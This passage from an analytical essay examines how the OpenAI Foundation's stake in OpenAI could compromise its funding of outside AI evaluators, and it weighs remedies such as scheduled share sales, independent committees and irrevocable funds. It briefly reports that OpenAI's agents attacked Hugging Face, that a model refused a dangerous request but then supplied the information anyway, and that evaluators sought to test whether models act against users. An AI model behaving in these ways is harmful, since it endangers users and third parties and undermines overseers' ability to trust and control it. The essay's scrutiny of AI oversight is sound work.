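Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks these conversations matter because employees can tell an assessor what it is missing. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts its embedded team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. An employee worried about losing their job is unlikely to raise a concern under those conditions, especially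 after the October dismissals.

Korbak was blunter. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly.

OpenAI replied in part that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments. A spokesperson said the company expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

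There are good reasons to start small, since outsiders with full access could leak trade secrets or expose OpenAI's models to thieves, and neither side has much experience of working this way. These reasons would have justified a more cautious promise in September, but a short list of approved contacts is still not employee-like access.

Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI chose credible assessors and gave them valuable work when no one was forcing it to, but he says the pilots don't meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI says the pilots fulfill commitments it made under what Mowshowitz calls the White House Accord. He finds this plausible, but OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge.

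EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed its four-month pilot. Apollo might therefore be unable to answer most of what it set out to learn, including whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it. In September, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned that such assessments "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

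This weakens any argument that the Foundation could make up for OpenAI's reluctance by giving evaluators more money. A $20 million grant would let Apollo hire more researchers, but they couldn't examine systems that OpenAI wouldn't show them. The company decides on access first, so the Foundation's grantmaking isn't to blame for every weakness in outside oversight.

### How evaluators pay their staff

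An evaluator that refuses a company's money needs other funding to pay its staff. Transluce's researchers, for example, still need salaries during the six weeks for which OpenAI pays them nothing.

METR, which has one of the best-known funding policies, takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free model access and computing credits from them. It relies on donations, including about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which brings together wealthy donors to fund large charitable projects.

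Free access is valuable to an evaluator, and a company can withdraw it. So METR's policy removes one source of pressure but can't make METR fully independent of the companies it studies. The same is true of Transluce, which depends on OpenAI's computers and goodwill for the larger assessment it hopes to conduct next year.

Some evaluators also have commercial interests. Apollo offers a monitoring tool called Watcher, and if it sells the tool to AI developers, it will be evaluating potential customers. Goodfire is a private, venture-backed company whose investors include Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. That investment could give Goodfire a reason to judge OpenAI harshly, while its work for OpenAI could give it a reason to be lenient. Neither possibility shows that its findings are biased.

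Redwood Research shows how an outside donor can help. It was one of the two groups that OpenAI brought in after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and Stan reported that it runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The money didn't come from OpenAI or a charity that owns OpenAI stock.

Redwood still needed OpenAI's cooperation to examine the incident, but OpenAI couldn't have cut off Redwood's funding in retaliation for a report it disliked. An evaluator with a large grant from the OpenAI Foundation would have less protection, because most of the people who control that grant also sit on the company's board.

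Coefficient has its own ties to AI companies. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Facebook's parent company, Meta, develops AI models. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, and reportedly later moved that stake into a charitable vehicle. When Coefficient was called Open Philanthropy, it gave OpenAI's nonprofit $30 million and got a board seat in return.

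A skeptic could therefore reverse the argument about the Foundation and say that Coefficient has an interest in criticism of OpenAI, because that criticism might help Anthropic. This is a fair reason to check Redwood's evidence carefully, but not to ignore the findings. The conflict would be smaller if Coefficient also funded equally tough work on Anthropic.

### Does money for scrutiny depend on AI valuations?

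Stan's claim that scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on AI companies' valuations rests largely on Berger's forecast of $40 billion a year in new giving, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. But the forecast comes from a model, and nobody has promised the money. Only some of it would go to AI safety, and only some of that to groups that investigate AI companies.

"Increasingly" is fair as a prediction but premature as a description of how evaluators are funded today. Redwood partly supports the opposite conclusion, since most of its main funder's wealth began with a social network, long before anyone was buying shares in OpenAI. Government-funded evaluators are another exception, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which also tests advanced models.

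If the forecast is right, a shortage of money would probably not be the main danger. Even if AI valuations fell by 75 percent and the new giving fell in proportion, to $10 billion a year, it could fund about 277 grants the size of Redwood's every year. A tiny fraction of that could pay for all the outside evaluators now working with OpenAI.

A fall in the value of AI companies' shares could do more harm if a serious AI accident caused it, because donors might then cut their grants just when evaluators had the most to investigate. The delay to OpenAI's listing has a similar but milder effect, since it holds up money that its shareholders might have given to safety research.

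The larger problem is that donors who still own AI stock may prefer some findings to others. Two former OpenAI employees with $100 million each in OpenAI shares might both want to fund evaluators. If one sells her shares when OpenAI goes public and puts the money in government bonds, her wealth still came from OpenAI's valuation but no longer depends on it. If the other keeps her shares, a report that cuts OpenAI's value by 5 percent would cost her $5 million. Stan's claim covers both donors, but only the second has a continuing financial reason to avoid such a report.

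The Foundation is in the same position as the second donor, but with far more money at stake. At November's valuation, the same 5 percent fall would cost it about $14 billion, nearly 400 times Redwood's grant.

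## Ways to make the grantmaking more independent

Three conflicts of interest could affect a Foundation grant to people who scrutinize OpenAI: directors' personal business ties, their duties to two boards, and the Foundation's dependence on OpenAI's share price. Only one of the six remedies below, a permanent gift to an outside body, addresses all three, and it does so only for the money given.

| Remedy | Conflicts it removes | Main cost | Foundation's position, early December 2026 |
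|---|---|---|---|
| Sell shares on a fixed schedule and diversify | Dependence on the share price, gradually | Lost gains if OpenAI keeps growing | No announced plan |
| Grant committee with no OpenAI ties | Personal ties, duties to two boards | Fewer people who know the company | None announced |
| Large irrevocable gift to an independent body | All three, for that money | The Foundation can't correct mistakes | Uses go-betweens for local news; none announced for oversight |
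| Long unrestricted grants with publication rights | None, but grantees have less to fear | Harder to stop paying for poor work | Partly adopted |
| Public database with reasons and recusals | None, but outsiders could detect bias | Staff time, some sensitive details | Names grantees in some programs, without recusals |
| Fully separate board | Duties to two boards | Weaker ties to the company | Rejected in 2025; two of eleven directors are now separate |

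### Selling shares on a schedule

The Foundation could promise to sell a tenth of its remaining OpenAI shares every year and invest the money elsewhere. At November's valuation, the first year's sales would raise about $28 billion. That is probably more than private investors would buy, so the sales would have to wait for a stock market listing.

Selling the foundation's shares on a fixed schedule is better than letting the directors choose when to sell, because that choice would give them a reason to put off funding an evaluation that might be awkward for OpenAI until the foundation had sold some shares.

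Diversifying this way is slow. After five years the Foundation would still own 59 percent of the shares it started with, and a 1 percent fall from today's price would cost it about $1.7 billion, compared with $2.8 billion now. A laboratory that applied for a grant in 2027 would face almost the same conflict as one that applied this year.

The Foundation would also have to choose its new investments carefully. A fund that tracks the US stock market puts a lot of money into Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies that profit from AI, so rules that slowed the whole industry would hurt the fund too. Government bonds would tie the Foundation's finances less closely to the industry. Unless the Foundation also gave up its warrant, it would keep some financial interest in OpenAI growing extremely fast.

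The Foundation would still control the company's board even if it sold all its ordinary shares, as Fortune (2026) pointed out. In its September update, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm that this will still be true after a stock market listing.

### Changing who decides

The foundation's board could give a small committee the final say over every grant that might affect OpenAI. Membership could be limited to people who don't work for the company, own shares in it, sit on its board or do business with it.

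The ban on business ties would exclude several directors even if they left the company's board. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Taylor's startup Sierra is an OpenAI partner, and Altman and D'Angelo hold equity in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring. Not For Private Gain notes that Vélez and Vince both run companies that OpenAI profiles as customers on its website. D'Angelo is also on the Safety and Security Committee, so the Foundation couldn't hand the job to that committee with its current members.

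Kolter and Christiano are the obvious candidates among the current directors, though Christiano would have to sell any OpenAI shares he still owns. The Foundation could add outsiders, such as a retired drug regulator or an academic who studies auditing.

Such a committee would still depend on the Foundation's budget. If the full board set the committee's funding every year, the board could cut it after an unwelcome report. Guaranteeing the committee a fixed sum for five years would make that much harder.

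A fully separate board would go further, because none of the Foundation's directors would vote on OpenAI Group's board. Directors would no longer have conflicting duties from serving on both boards, but the Foundation would still depend on OpenAI's share price. OpenAI in effect rejected this remedy when it chose shared directors at the closing.

Not For Private Gain has asked for smaller changes with the same aim. It calls for the nonprofit to have an independent chief executive who is qualified to oversee the company as well as give away money. It also asks OpenAI to describe occasions when directors' loyalties to the nonprofit and the company conflicted and what they decided, and to say whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers.

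### The case against strict separation

A committee of outsiders would lack the insiders' expertise. It might spend $5 million on a well-written proposal to repeat work that OpenAI finished a year ago. The committee could draw on that expertise without giving insiders a vote. It could ask OpenAI's staff for written comments on a proposal, publish the comments later, and make its own decision.

Separation could also slow the grants down. In a hiring announcement, the OpenAI Foundation listed more than 20 open roles, including a head of grant operations, and said it wanted to move "with the urgency of a startup". A new institution would have even less in place. If it took 18 months to hire people and agree on rules, several generations of AI models would come out before it funded its first test. This is a good reason to send the first grants through organizations that already have staff and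 a list of vetted proposals.

The most serious objection is that directors who rarely see the company's executives may learn about a dangerous model too late, or have more trouble getting the company to do what they want.

Kolter's experience suggests that a director can manage this without sitting on the company's board. According to Not For Private Gain, he testified at the Musk trial that his committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model and had met no resistance. He was describing his own committee's work, and the public doesn't know which models he meant. Still, the directors who vote on the company's board didn't prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

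The objection is also about supervising the company, which is a different job from choosing grantees. The Foundation could divide these jobs between two nonprofits. One would keep the Class N stock and the safety committee. The other, with its own board, would receive the ordinary shares and make the grants.

California's health insurers offer a partial model of how a charity can start out with a lot of company stock and still have its own board. The San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI’s Charitable Assets* reports that Blue Cross of California funded two independent foundations with cash and stock worth more than $3 billion. Health Net gave another $300 million in cash and 80 percent of the stock of its new for-profit company.

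After a split, the grantmaking charity would depend on OpenAI's share price until it sold most of its stock, and the controlling nonprofit would need another way to pay for its work. But the split would take the company's directors out of grantmaking without weakening the power over the company that the attorneys general wanted the Foundation to keep.

### Better terms and better records

The Foundation could make its grants safer for critics even if the same people kept choosing the grantees. A five-year grant, for example, could let the grantee publish without the Foundation's approval, give the Foundation no early access to reports, and require it to give a year's notice before ending funding. The terms could allow the Foundation to withhold payment for fraud or failure to do the work, but not because of the grantee's findings.

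SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, is the best example so far. It has announced a $17.2 million grant from the Foundation for its division that watches for new outbreaks. A separate division tests AI models, including OpenAI's. The grant gives OpenAI and the Foundation no formal control over what SecureBio publishes about any model. While the grant application was pending, the testing division published a critical evaluation of GPT-5.5. In some tests, the model appeared to refuse a dangerous request and then supplied the information in a closely related answer.

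This is evidence that an unfavorable report about OpenAI doesn't rule out a Foundation grant. But this grant pays for outbreak detection, so it is unclear whether the Foundation would fund the tests themselves.

Good grant terms also don't help applicants whom the Foundation turns down. A public database could help them if it covered rejections as well as grants. Each entry would give the amount, the purpose, the reason for the decision, the people who approved it and anyone who recused themselves. The Foundation could protect rejected applicants by publishing totals instead of their names.

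Suppose the database showed that the Foundation had funded 20 of 60 biosecurity proposals (33 percent) but only 3 of 40 proposals to test AI models (7.5 percent). The gap wouldn't prove bias, since the testing proposals might have been worse, but it would show outsiders which decisions to examine. Outsiders currently have no such data. Even the announcement of the 2026 community grants, which named every grantee, didn't include rejection figures by subject or list any recusals.

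Official reasons for grants can be bland, and lawyers would probably check every sentence. The Foundation could start by publishing its conflict-of-interest policy, which would be easier. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, put a summary of its policy online, with a section on conflicts in investigating and recommending grants.

### Letting someone else choose

The Foundation could also give a large sum to an independent body and have no say in who receives it. OpenAI has done this on a small scale, giving $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had already vetted a large pool of proposals. OpenAI said it contributed about £5.6 million of the fund's total of more than £27 million, or roughly a fifth, and that the money would not influence the existing selection process. The announcement doesn't mention the Foundation, and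 the fund pays for AI safety research, not investigations of AI companies.

The Foundation does something similar for local news. Its community fund supports the American Journalism Project, which invests in a network of nonprofit newsrooms, so the Foundation doesn't have to assess each newsroom itself. It could use the same method for oversight.

Giving grants through an outside intermediary can protect their independence only while the intermediary operates. The Meridian Institute initially ran the AI Safety Fund, which has more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the institute said in June 2025 that it was winding down. The Forum, an industry body that those four companies founded, announced the new grantees itself. An agreement with an intermediary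 should therefore name a successor that the funders don't control.

Who appoints the first trustees matters just as much, because if the Foundation picked them all, it could choose people who dislike confrontation and never have to interfere afterwards. Universities, scientific academies and consumer groups could each appoint some instead. Trustees should also own no shares in any AI developer, including OpenAI's competitors.

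### A $1 billion fund under three designs

A fund meant to give oversight groups $100 million a year for ten years would need $1 billion in total, less than 0.4 percent of what the Foundation's shares were worth in November. But OpenAI's share price could halve just after the second payment and stay at that level. Shares in even very profitable companies can fall this sharply. Novo Nordisk's lost nearly half their value in 2025.

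Under the first design, the Foundation decides each year whether to renew the fund. Under the second, it sets aside $1 billion of OpenAI shares at the start and has to give the fund a tenth of them every year, which the fund sells at once. Under the third, the Foundation sells shares first and gives the fund $1 billion in cash on the first day. The figures leave out interest.

| Design | Paid to grantees in each of the first two years | Paid in each year after the fall | Ten-year total |
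|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly renewal | $100 million | Anything from nothing to $100 million | $200 million to $1 billion |
| Locked schedule in shares | $100 million | $50 million | $600 million |
| Cash at once | $100 million | $100 million | $1 billion |

With yearly renewal, the fall wouldn't force the Foundation to cut the $100 million fund, because it would still own about $140 billion of stock. But the board might want to save money after the Foundation had lost $140 billion. If it halved the fund, it could spread the cut evenly or take all of it from the laboratory whose report had started the fall, and grantees would know this before they published.

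The locked schedule prevents that kind of retaliation, but it gives the fund the same conflict of interest as the Foundation. After the second payment, the fund is still owed shares worth $800 million, so a report that lowered OpenAI's value by 5 percent would cost it $40 million. If people believed an evaluator's findings and it lost half its income as a result, it might have to dismiss 20 of its 40 employees. If the share price doubled instead, the ten-year total would be $1.8 billion, which gives everyone at the fund a reason to hope for good news about OpenAI.

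The Foundation could protect grantees from a fall in OpenAI's share price by committing a fixed dollar amount each year instead of a fixed number of shares. If the price halved, the Foundation would have to transfer twice as many shares each year, and grantees would still receive $100 million. This works well as long as the fund receiving the shares can sell them quickly, which isn't certain before OpenAI goes public.

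A cash fund would protect grantees best, because their income wouldn't depend on OpenAI's shares or on anyone's opinion of their last report. If the fund earned 4 percent interest, it could pay out about $123 million a year for ten years. It would be especially useful after a crash in AI shares, because many of the other donors who might step in are waiting to sell AI shares themselves, according to Stan.

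In exchange for this certainty, the Foundation would give up any later gains on the shares it sold to create the fund. If OpenAI's shares rose 12 percent a year, those shares would be worth $3.1 billion after ten years. The Foundation also couldn't take the money back if the fund were badly run. Both drawbacks seem acceptable for such a small part of its wealth, and a court or an attorney general could have the power to replace trustees who misused the money.

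### What happened at other foundations

The Novo Nordisk Foundation's position is the most similar to the OpenAI Foundation's. It uses a holding company to own a little over a quarter of the drugmaker Novo Nordisk's shares and control about three quarters of the votes. Critics of OpenAI admire the Danish foundation for having a separate board from the company's, but the two boards have become less separate. In late 2025, after a dispute over how fast to change the company's board, the foundation replaced most of the company's outside directors, and the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, also became the company's chair.

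The episode shows that a foundation can firmly control a company without filling the company's board with the foundation's own directors. It is a much weaker guide to grantmaking, because many of the groups that test AI models rely on donations, while government regulators decide whether Novo Nordisk's drugs are safe. Patients therefore don't rely on the foundation to pay for that scrutiny.

The Lilly Endowment, which the family behind the drugmaker Eli Lilly created in 1937, has its own board and staff but has kept much of its wealth in the company. It owns roughly a tenth of the shares. The endowment shrank in the 2000s when the shares lost more than half their value, but the company's diabetes and weight-loss drugs later made the endowment richer than ever. Both supporters and critics of diversification could fairly cite this history. It doesn't show how the endowment handles a conflict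 over grants, because the endowment gives mainly to religion, education and communities in Indiana and seldom has to consider a project that could hurt Eli Lilly.

The authorities may oppose diversification, as they did with the Hershey Trust, which controls the chocolate maker Hershey on behalf of a school for children from poor families. In 2002 the trust's directors tried to sell the company so that the school wouldn't depend on one business. Pennsylvania's attorney general got a court order to stop them, amid fears for local jobs, and the directors dropped the plan. But that sale would have ended the trust's control of the company, unlike a sale of the OpenAI Foundation's ordinary shares. The trust also supports only the school, so it doesn't have to decide whether to fund the company's critics.

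The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World shows that formal safeguards may not convince others that a foundation is independent of its funder. Philip Morris International, the cigarette company, promised it about $80 million a year for 12 years from 2018. The foundation had its own board and rules that protected its research from the company. The World Health Organization still refused to work with it and urged governments to do the same, and more than a dozen North American public health schools said they wouldn't take its money.

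In 2020 the two sides changed their agreement and cut the later promised payments by about half. In 2023 the company made a final payment, and the foundation then changed its name and stopped taking tobacco money. A body with one funder can hardly refuse when that funder asks for new terms, so a locked payment schedule for AI oversight should require an outsider's consent to any change.

The comparison with tobacco is too harsh in one respect, because AI researchers are not boycotting OpenAI the way public health researchers boycott cigarette companies. They had decades of evidence that the companies had deceived them, and an international treaty requires governments to keep the industry out of health policy. Respected evaluators already work inside OpenAI, so a fund with OpenAI money would probably find good grantees. It might still have trouble convincing the public that it was independent,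 especially if its first reports were mild.

### Who could require these changes?

The Foundation's board could adopt nearly all of these remedies by a vote. If it doesn't want to, pressure is most likely to come from the two attorneys general. The California Attorney General can't add terms to the 2025 agreement on his own, but he kept all his other powers over charitable assets in the state.

California's attorney general also has reasons to use his powers over the Foundation. His office is already investigating OpenAI, and the Eyes on OpenAI coalition has asked him to act before the company lists its shares. According to the Economic Security Project, the coalition wants an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of whether the Foundation's governance protects it from conflicts of interest. A settlement could include a grant committee or a public database. Pennsylvania's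 attorney general set a precedent in 2016 by persuading the Hershey trust to accept limits on its directors' terms and pay.

Congress could go further and apply the rules for private foundations to any charity with most of its wealth in one company. That would force the Foundation to give money away much faster, but it would do little to reduce the conflict of interest. The Foundation could meet the limit on business holdings by selling about a ninth of its shares, and it would still own a fifth of OpenAI.
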